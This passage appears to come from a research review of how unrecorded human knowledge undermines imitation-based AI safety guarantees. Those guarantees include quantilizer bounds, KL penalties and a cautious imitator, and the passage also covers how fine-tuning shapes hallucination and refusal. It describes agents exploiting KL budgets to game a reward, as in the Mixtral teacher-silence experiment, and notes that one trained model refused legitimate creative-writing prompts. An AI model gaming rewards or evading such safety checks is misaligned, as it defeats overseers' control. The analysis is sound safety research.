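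The model could learn the first ten digits of the padlock's combination but not the last five, and could also learn that the padlock opens once a demonstrator has finished with the last switches. Douglas and colleagues illustrate the resulting overconfidence with three unknown switches. Flipping them in order tries only four of the eight combinations, yet a model trained on the demonstrations would be almost certain that the padlock then opens.

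The researchers measured delusion as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the model's predictions of success and the correct ones. For scale, certainty of success when the true chance is one in four gives ln 4, or about 1.386. They then fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. This dataset consisted of the model's own games, marked as failures when it hadn't found the code:

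| Model | Delusion | Padlocks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the demonstrations | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| Then fine-tuned on its own games | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| Trained only on random play | not reported | 0.05% |

Delusion fell to about an eighth, but the success rate barely changed. A player who flips each of the five unknown switches once tries 6 of the 32 combinations and opens the padlock 19% of the time. The fine-tuned model therefore predicted its chances much better but did not learn to keep searching. The demonstrations still helped, since the model trained only on random play almost never succeeded.

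A short proof in the paper shows why fine-tuning helps. Let o be what the expert saw, a the action and s the result. From the demonstrations, the model learns

Q(s | a) = Σ_o P(s | a, o) · P(o) · π(a | o)/P(a)

The last ratio shows how much more often the expert takes action a after seeing o. The model chooses without seeing o, so the ratio is 1 when it acts. For example, a stock trader who can tell when a price will rise profits from every purchase in the record. If prices rise half the time and the model buys at random, half of its purchases lose money, and retraining it on its own purchases lowers its predicted chance of profit from 1 to 1/2. The engineer doesn't need to know what the trader saw, but does need the real results of the model's purchases. Generated text on the web usually lacks such results.

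### Confident answers from people who knew

Gao's *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated* (2021) applies a similar argument to confidence. People who know a fact state it without asking or checking, and a model that imitates them learns to ask and check as often as they did. When the model lacks the fact, it guesses and writes as confidently as someone who knew. Suppose authors can answer 95 of 100 questions and admit ignorance on the other five, while the model can answer only 40. If the model also admits ignorance five times, it has to guess at least 55 answers.

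The same problem arises when the people being imitated have a skill that the model lacks. People who are good at mental arithmetic rarely use a calculator, so a model trained to imitate them will use one too rarely if it is bad at mental arithmetic. Gao thinks the worst feature of this failure is that nothing in the output shows where the model has guessed.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested how a model responds when it doesn't know the answer. They varied only the answers given in training for questions that were unfamiliar to the model. When those answers were half B and half C on a multiple-choice test, the model's answers to new unfamiliar questions shifted toward the same split.

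They also trained two models on trivia questions, using the same number of "I don't know" answers for each. In one model's training, those answers went with the questions that were unfamiliar to it, and it later answered "I don't know" more often as new questions became less familiar. In the other's, they were assigned regardless of familiarity, and how often it gave that answer didn't depend on what it knew. This supports Gao's argument, because admissions of ignorance in human writing reflect gaps in the writers' knowledge, which may be quite different from the gaps in the model's.

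Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested the argument on longer answers. They split the example answers in a public dataset into single claims and asked a model, Qwen 3 4B, five questions about each claim before fine-tuning. A claim counted as known if the model's answers confirmed it on at least two questions and contradicted it on no more than two. They then fine-tuned the model on answers with different shares of known claims and had it write 500 short biographies:

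| Known claims in the training answers | Claims in biographies that sources support | Biographies refused | Supported claims in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 | 2,679 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 | 4,268 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 | 3,680 |

All three training sets contained the same 302 refusals, but the model learned to refuse often only when the other answers contained no facts unfamiliar to it. The other two sets also included answers that confidently stated unfamiliar facts, which probably weakened the link between unfamiliarity and refusal.

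The result fits the cloning account, but much of the improvement came from declining to write about obscure people, and the total number of true statements fell. The known-only answers also contained more claims each, which the researchers didn't control for. Models can also learn to refuse requests they should answer. In an instruction-following test, a model trained with this method refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

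### Forgetting, rare facts and exam scores

Other evidence for the cloning account is harder to interpret. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned a Google model on questions it had never answered correctly in 170 attempts. The model learned these answers slowly. By the time it had learned them all, its accuracy had fallen from 37.5% to 25.8% on new questions and from 95.6% to 55.8% on questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning.

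Researchers took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". The trained model answered only 58.7% of the test questions but got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when trained on the original answers. It therefore answered about 36% of all questions correctly.

A habit of answering without knowledge could explain the drop in accuracy, but so could forgetting. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, distinguished between these explanations by teaching models which country each of many invented places is in. Some places had city-like names such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. Both kinds train a model to state facts it didn't know, so the cloning account predicts similar damage. After training on a million facts, accuracy on real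 places had dropped by 39 percentage points with the city-like names and by at most 4 points with the identifiers.

They conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things. With 10,000 facts, the damage rose steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more like those of real cities. A penalty for changing the model's existing predictions reduced the damage in their main experiment from about 15 points to 2.

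Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model once answered the question correctly. Gao's argument is about facts the model never learned, so both accounts can be true. The large drop in accuracy that Gekhman and colleagues found on questions the model had reliably answered correctly now looks more like forgetting, but the experiments on unfamiliar questions and biographies still favor the cloning explanation.

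Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace many errors to pretraining itself. Their proof treats a language model as a judge of whether statements are valid, by checking whether it gives each one more than a certain probability. If half the statements are valid and half are errors, the share of errors the model generates is at least

2 × (its error rate as a judge) − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − (its miscalibration)

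If the training text never mentions someone, the model can only guess whether a given date is that person's birthday, so it will misjudge about half the time. A well-calibrated model that tries to produce the birthday itself will nearly always be wrong, because 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. The theory also predicts that if 20% of birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model will make errors on at least 20% of birthdays.

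A fact that appears only once in the training text differs from hidden state because the author wrote it down, but the model still fails to learn it. According to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), recurring patterns such as grammar don't cause these unavoidable errors.

A model can also fail to use facts it has. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) constructs tests in which models take a shortcut to a wrong answer, although separate questions show they have the relevant facts. This resembles the clone that relies on the brake light even though the pedestrian is in plain view.

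### Can a model supply the author's missing thoughts?

Some researchers try to restore what writers left out by having a language model write out the thinking that might have led to a passage. They then train on the thinking and the passage together. In the terms of Ortega and colleagues, this means proposing the hidden causes needed to explain the data.

Filling in the missing thoughts should help when they use only information that the model has. Suppose a textbook states that 17 × 24 = 408. A model can fill in the intermediate step 340 + 68 and learn to multiply this way, even if the author used a calculator.

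Suppose a biographer found a birthday in a parish register. The inferred thought might be "the register lists September 30". A model trained on many such thoughts could learn to write that a register lists some date and then repeat the date, inventing both the source and the date. The thoughts looked reasonable in training because whoever inferred them could already see the answer, but the model has to write the thought before the answer.

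Reasoning can also bring out facts that a model has stored but doesn't give when asked directly, according to work that Kaplan and colleagues cite, though it can't supply facts that the model never stored.

The text alone can't show whether the reasons a model infers are the author's. Suppose a doctor gives antibiotics to patients who look very ill, most of whom also have a fever. The notes record only the fever and the prescription, so a model infers "fever, therefore antibiotics". It would then wrongly predict antibiotics for a patient who has a fever but looks well. A model can multiply correctly using different reasons from the author's, but to predict what this doctor would do with new patients, it needs the doctor's reasons or others that lead to the same choices.

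### Learning from consequences

In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to give answers that score well. The thoughts it writes before answering only have to lead it to good answers, whether or not any author had those thoughts. The model also writes its answers without an author's knowledge to draw on, so a confident guess can lower the score if it is wrong.

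Whether scoring a model's answers teaches it honesty depends on the scores. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When "I don't know" also got −3, guessing could only help, and the model guessed more often as questions became less familiar. When "I don't know" got 0, answering raised the expected score only if the chance of being right was above 60%, and the model admitted ignorance more often as questions became less familiar.

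Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Models therefore score higher on average by guessing than by admitting ignorance, and Kalai and colleagues use this to explain why false statements survive later training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident answers, so a reward based on their judgments can favor a fluent made-up answer over an honest "I don't know". OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate* acknowledges that later training doesn't fully remove hallucinations, but argues that they aren't inevitable, because models can abstain.

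Becker and colleagues also tested OLMo 3 7B, a model whose developers published it after each stage of training:

| Stage | Supported claims in biographies | Biographies refused | Supported claims about a wider range of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 30.7% | 9 | 77.9% |
| Learning to prefer the better of two answers | 45.7% | 200 | 76.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 51.8% | 229 | 78.5% |

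Most of the gain on biographies came before reinforcement learning and coincided with a large rise in refusals. Accuracy on the wider range of topics hardly changed. The stages also used different data, so the table can't show how much of the change came from learning from consequences. Both models that Becker and colleagues tested are small, and the effects may be quite different in the largest current models.

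Learning from its own results can also correct a model's expectations about how well it will play. Douglas and colleagues describe a game with three choices between diamonds and hearts. Three diamonds always win, and starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows. Every other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, two-thirds of the winners started with a heart, so a model asked to imitate a winner starts with a diamond one time in three. It treats a first diamond as the move of a random player who will probably pick a heart later and lose, although the model would pick two more diamonds and win.

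Repeatedly retraining the model on its own winning games raises the chance that it starts with a diamond to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. In tic-tac-toe, two rounds of similar retraining raised a model's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first against a random opponent, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as 1/2.

Gao also expects reinforcement learning to improve calibration, but warns that a model may exploit flaws in the reward. Engineers often limit such exploitation with a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. The usual penalty applies to changes in confidence as it does to any other change, so it also hinders the correction of false confidence.

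## What does hidden human state do to safety guarantees that rest on imitating people?

The penalty for moving too far from a pretrained model is one of several safety measures that treat imitated human behavior as the standard of acceptable conduct. Another is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015. It is easier to analyze because it has a simple bound on expected harm.

### The quantilizer's bound

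A quantilizer needs a base distribution D over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by estimated utility, keeps the top fraction q and samples from these in proportion to D. With q = 1 it only imitates, and with q = 0.1 it takes a random action from the best tenth of what a person might do.

Quantilizers are meant to limit the damage from a badly specified goal. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, gives the example of a system that has to reduce cancer rates and could do so by spreading another fatal illness. People rarely do such things, so a quantilizer is unlikely to choose this plan even if it scores highly on the utility function.

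To derive the bound, let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. Actions below the cutoff have Q(a) = 0. The top fraction has a total probability of q under D, so scaling it up to 1 gives each action in it a probability of D(a)/q. An action exactly at the cutoff gets whatever remains, which is at most D(a)/q. Therefore Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. If c(a) is the cost of an action and is never negative, then

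Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most the base distribution's expected harm divided by q. This holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. With q = 0.1, the limit is ten times the base distribution's expected harm, and with q = 0.01 it is a hundred times.

The quantilizer's bound is a multiple of the expected cost under the distribution it samples from. If that distribution comes from a clone, the expected cost is the clone's, which can differ from the person's.

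*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explicitly assumes that true performance is the stated reward plus an unstated one, and that human demonstrations lose at most k of the unstated reward on average. The reasoning is that teachers may forget to write something down but will still show it in what they do. Under these assumptions, the quantilizer loses at most k/q. But Carey's unstated reward depends only on the action, so the same action has to be equally good whoever takes it.

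Carey also tested quantilizers on three games, using human demonstrations and deliberately flawed rewards. Programs that maximized the reward exploited the flaws and did worse than quantilizers. Only a quantilizer with q = 0.01 in a robot-hopping task did much better than plain imitation, and in the other two games quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey notes that a learned quantilizer has only samples from the base distribution, so the theoretical guarantee may not hold exactly. The experiments did not examine hidden state.

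### A lever and an unrecorded track

Suppose a person pulls a lever that sends a wagon down a track, but only when they see the track is clear. The track is clear half the time. The person pulls the lever on 10% of all occasions, which is 20% of the clear ones, and never has an accident. The record contains the pulls but not what the person saw.

The best possible clone pulls on 10% of occasions, whatever the state of the track. Half of its pulls send a wagon down a blocked track, so it has accidents on 5% of occasions.

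Now suppose a quantilizer samples from the clone and ranks pulling above not pulling. This ranking is reasonable given the record, because every recorded pull went well. With q = 0.1, the top tenth consists entirely of pulls, so the quantilizer always pulls:

| q | Occasions with a pull | Accidents | Bound from the clone's accidents | Bound from the person's accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain clone) | 10% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
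| 0.5 | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The theorem holds in every row, and the quantilizer does exactly as much harm as the bound allows. An engineer who put the person's accident rate into the formula would wrongly expect no accidents, because that rate is zero and zero divided by any q is zero.

The bound would be safe if the quantilizer sampled from the person's choices at that moment. On a blocked track the person never pulls, so the quantilizer wouldn't either. On a clear track the person pulls one time in five, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would always pull. Overall, it would pull on half of all occasions, five times as often as the person, without causing an accident.

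Small errors matter more for a quantilizer than for a clone. In the random models of Kumor and colleagues, a clone with the wrong inputs did about 0.25% worse on average. If a clone causes extra harm on 0.25% of occasions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause it on 25%.

### Why a small divergence doesn't limit the harm

The usual penalty for moving away from a pretrained base model is based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the new policy and Q is the base model's policy, the KL divergence is the average of ln(P/Q) over the actions P takes. It is infinite if P ever takes an action that Q never takes, which makes it attractive for safety.

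Measured on the record, the KL divergence between the clone and the person at the lever is zero, since both pull 10% of the time. It looks very different if we include the track:

| Track | Action | Person | Clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Pull | 10% | 5% |
| Clear | Don't pull | 40% | 45% |
| Blocked | Pull | 0% | 5% |
| Blocked | Don't pull | 50% | 45% |

The clone does something the person never does, so its KL divergence from the person is infinite. Leaving out a variable can lower a KL divergence but never raise it. A small divergence on the recorded variables therefore limits changes in harm that depends only on those variables, but not in harm that also depends on unrecorded ones.

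Adding accidents to the record wouldn't change the penalty either, because engineers calculate it from the probabilities of the actions, not from what happens afterward. To detect a difference in accidents, an engineer would have to run the clone and compare its results with the person's.

Optimizing a reward under the penalty makes the harm worse, as it does for the quantilizer. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a base policy π₀:

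π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(R(a)/β)

Suppose pulling the lever earns a reward of 1 and not pulling earns 0. With β = 1, the optimized policy pulls on 23% of occasions and has accidents on 12%. With β = 0.25, it pulls on 86% and has accidents on 43%. Even a policy that always pulls has a KL divergence of only ln 10, or about 2.3 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms).

Weak penalties are common in practice. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) uses a KL penalty toward a frozen base model and reports that training was stable only when the penalty's coefficient, β, was extremely small.

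*Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* explains that quantilizers and KL penalties use measures from the same family. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, while the measure at the far end of the family takes the largest value of this logarithm. A quantilizer keeps that largest value at or below ln(1/q), so its KL divergence can't exceed ln(1/q) either. Choosing a different measure from the family doesn't help with the lever, because each one still compares the new policy with the clone.

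### An imitator that is unsure what people would do

KL penalties toward an imitation model have a second weakness that doesn't require hidden state. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that maximizes a reward while staying close to a model that predicts what trusted people would do.

An agent can stay close to a model of people without staying close to the people themselves. A good predictive model has to give some probability to actions that people would in fact never take, because its data can't rule them out. Suppose it gives one such action a probability of 0.1%. The model is still an excellent imitation, and an agent that copies it exactly has zero divergence from it, but the agent's divergence from the people is infinite.

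Their main theorem shows how an agent could exploit this. It assumes an idealized predictor that gives some weight to every computable policy, and more to those with shorter programs. For any program that models how people behave, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some simple event first happens, and then predicts that people will pursue the agent's reward. Past data can't distinguish the two programs because the event has never happened.

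If the extra instructions take 20 bits (an invented number), the longer programs keep at least about a millionth of the predictor's total probability. Once the event happens, the agent can switch to near-optimal pursuit of its reward while diverging from the predictor by at most 20 bits in total, or about 14 nats, however long it continues. More training data helps very little, since simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

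Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. The agent wrote a teacher's lines, Mixtral wrote a student's, and the agent earned a reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. With divergence limited to 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent used enough of that limit at the start to establish that the teacher said nothing, after which staying silent added almost no divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, it managed this only part of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts, it chose the unmodified model over the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of cases and over the 10-nat agent in 84.7%.

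A budget of 10 nats lets a policy always show a behavior that the base model would show in one conversation in 22,026 (e¹⁰). The researchers doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one in 22,000 recorded human conversations. The experiment is small and uses an old base model, but it supports the mechanism. It doesn't test the theorem's claim that nearly optimal policies are simple.

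The paper's model of people doesn't allow for hidden state. A trusted person's policy gives the probability of the next action from all previous actions and observations, and the imitator receives the same history. A person at the lever who also sees the track doesn't fit this model, because the imitator can't see the track, and more data would only make the imitator less uncertain without giving it that missing observation.

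### Guarantees for an imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is to use a different base model, the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator keeps a set of plausible candidates for the demonstrator's policy and takes each action with the lowest probability that any candidate assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

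Suppose one plausible candidate pulls the lever 10% of the time and another pulls it 30% of the time. The imitator pulls it with probability 10%, refrains with probability 70% and asks with probability 20%. It learns only from the demonstrator's actions, and it asks less often as the candidates' probabilities converge.

If the demonstrator's true policy is among the plausible candidates, the cautious imitator never takes an action on its own initiative more often than the demonstrator would. Any agent within a given divergence of the imitator is therefore also within that divergence of the demonstrator's policy, so using the imitator as a base model solves the problem of unfamiliar situations.

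Cohen and colleagues prove that events that would be unlikely with the demonstrator in control also stay unlikely with the imitator in control. They make two assumptions that bear on what the demonstrator knows:

- **Realizability:** the demonstrator's policy is on a known, countable list of policies, each of which depends only on the shared history, including who took each past action.
- **Fairness:** neither the environment nor the demonstrator's policy depends on whether the demonstrator or the imitator took an action.

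The lever satisfies realizability, because "pull one time in ten" is a policy on such a list. It violates fairness, because there is never an accident when the person pulls, but there is an accident half the time when the imitator does. A hidden fact that guides the person and affects the outcome violates fairness even if nothing in the environment detects who acted. This may be easy to miss, because the paper describes fairness roughly as having no access to the imitator's internals, a condition that nearly every environment seems to meet.

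The guarantee about unlikely events therefore doesn't apply to the lever. The results that don't need fairness still apply, but they don't prevent accidents. With high probability, the imitator's estimate that the person pulls the lever one time in ten becomes increasingly certain, and the imitator asks less and less often. Its accident rate approaches 5%, the same as the clone's.

The imitator avoids self-delusion more easily because the history records who took each action. A candidate policy can therefore treat the imitator's own actions as interventions, much as in counterfactual teaching.

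The paper uses a simulated travel agency to illustrate the kind of human intuition this method can handle. An employee chooses types of restaurant for three fussy clients but couldn't write down the probabilities behind the choices. Clients quit if the mix of recommendations becomes clearly wrong for them. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

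The employee's intuition is harmless here because the clients respond only to how often they get each kind of restaurant. If the employee had instead learned from each client that morning what they wanted that day, the imitator could reproduce the right mix of restaurants and still send people to the wrong one every evening.

The general bound on asking is far weaker than this simulation suggests. It limits the expected sum, over all time, of the cubes of the asking probabilities. With two actions, a prior probability of 1% for the true policy and a caution setting of 0.001, the limit is about 4.8 trillion. The exact cautious imitator also takes too much computation to run, and Cohen and colleagues call a practical approximation an open problem.

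### Ordinary accidents and human extinction

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced imitator of humans would very likely not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An imitator that gained such control and accepted extinction would be easy to distinguish from any person, and so an extremely poor imitation.

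Much of the safety argument for imitation still holds when some of the demonstrator's state is hidden. Taking control of humanity would presumably require a long series of actions that no record of ordinary people contains, so a good imitator would be unlikely to produce them, whatever it couldn't see. The argument is weaker for disasters that a single routine act can cause at the wrong moment, such as opening a valve that operators open every day, but only after checking a gauge that nobody records.

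Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, considers the objection that people have inputs a machine lacks. It replies that the prediction problem accounts for this difference, because the machine can predict what the person would do given the machine's own sensor readings. In the lever example, the clone makes that prediction perfectly and still has accidents.

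The essay rejects simple imitation for a different reason, which is that a robot may lack the person's abilities. In its example, a person stacks blocks in 3 seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack them but can fail exactly as the person does. By KL divergence, the robot's closest imitation is to fail every time, because the person never stacks slowly. A robot may thus have to depart from the person's behavior when it lacks an ability, as well as when it lacks information.

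### Can the guarantees be repaired?

Requests for help can prevent accidents if the relevant uncertainty triggers them. The cautious imitator requests help when its prediction of the person's action is uncertain, but at the lever the uncertainty that matters is about the track. An engineer could instead require the imitator to request approval before every pull. The person would then look at the track and refuse half of the requests, and the clone would pull on 5% of occasions without accidents. This requires a person to be available on 10% of occasions for the clone, and on every occasion for a quantilizer that always selects the pull. Someone also has to know in advance that pulling, unlike other actions, depends on an unrecorded fact.

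Engineers can also restrict imitation to tasks where the harm is imitable, meaning that an imitator can match the person's distribution of harm without observing the hidden state. The average harm in the person's record is then the right value to use in the quantilizer's bound.

If the task isn't imitable, an engineer might assume a limit on how strong the hidden influence can be. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018) proves that if this limit is correct, recorded data can guarantee an improvement over a baseline policy, apart from errors that shrink as the data grow. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) similarly gives a method for finding the policy with the best worst-case gain over a baseline, and *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) extends its bounds to such comparisons. The baseline must use only recorded information,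 as a policy of never pulling the lever does, so the guarantee doesn't compare the new policy with the person.

A careful demonstrator is the worst case for this approach. These methods usually limit how much a hidden fact can change the odds of an action. At the lever, a blocked track reduces the odds of a pull to zero, so no finite limit is correct. Any finite limit implies that the person would sometimes have pulled the lever while the track was blocked. Since the record contains no accidents, anyone using the method would conclude that pulling is always safe.

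Another option is to measure the clone's own harm in supervised trials and use that number in the bound. These trials would quickly reveal an accident rate of 5%. Rare disasters are harder to rule out, because showing with 95% confidence that a disaster happens less than once in a million runs takes about three million runs without one. Human records are attractive as a safety standard partly because they seem to provide this evidence without new trials.

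The most direct way to remove the problem is to give the person and the imitator the same view. With a perfect camera on the track, the clone pulls only when the track is clear, and so does a quantilizer that samples from it. An imperfect camera only reduces the problem. If the camera shows 2% of blocked tracks as clear and makes no other errors, the clone has accidents on about 0.2% of occasions. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 pulls whenever the image looks clear, which raises the accident rate to 1%. The person still has no accidents.
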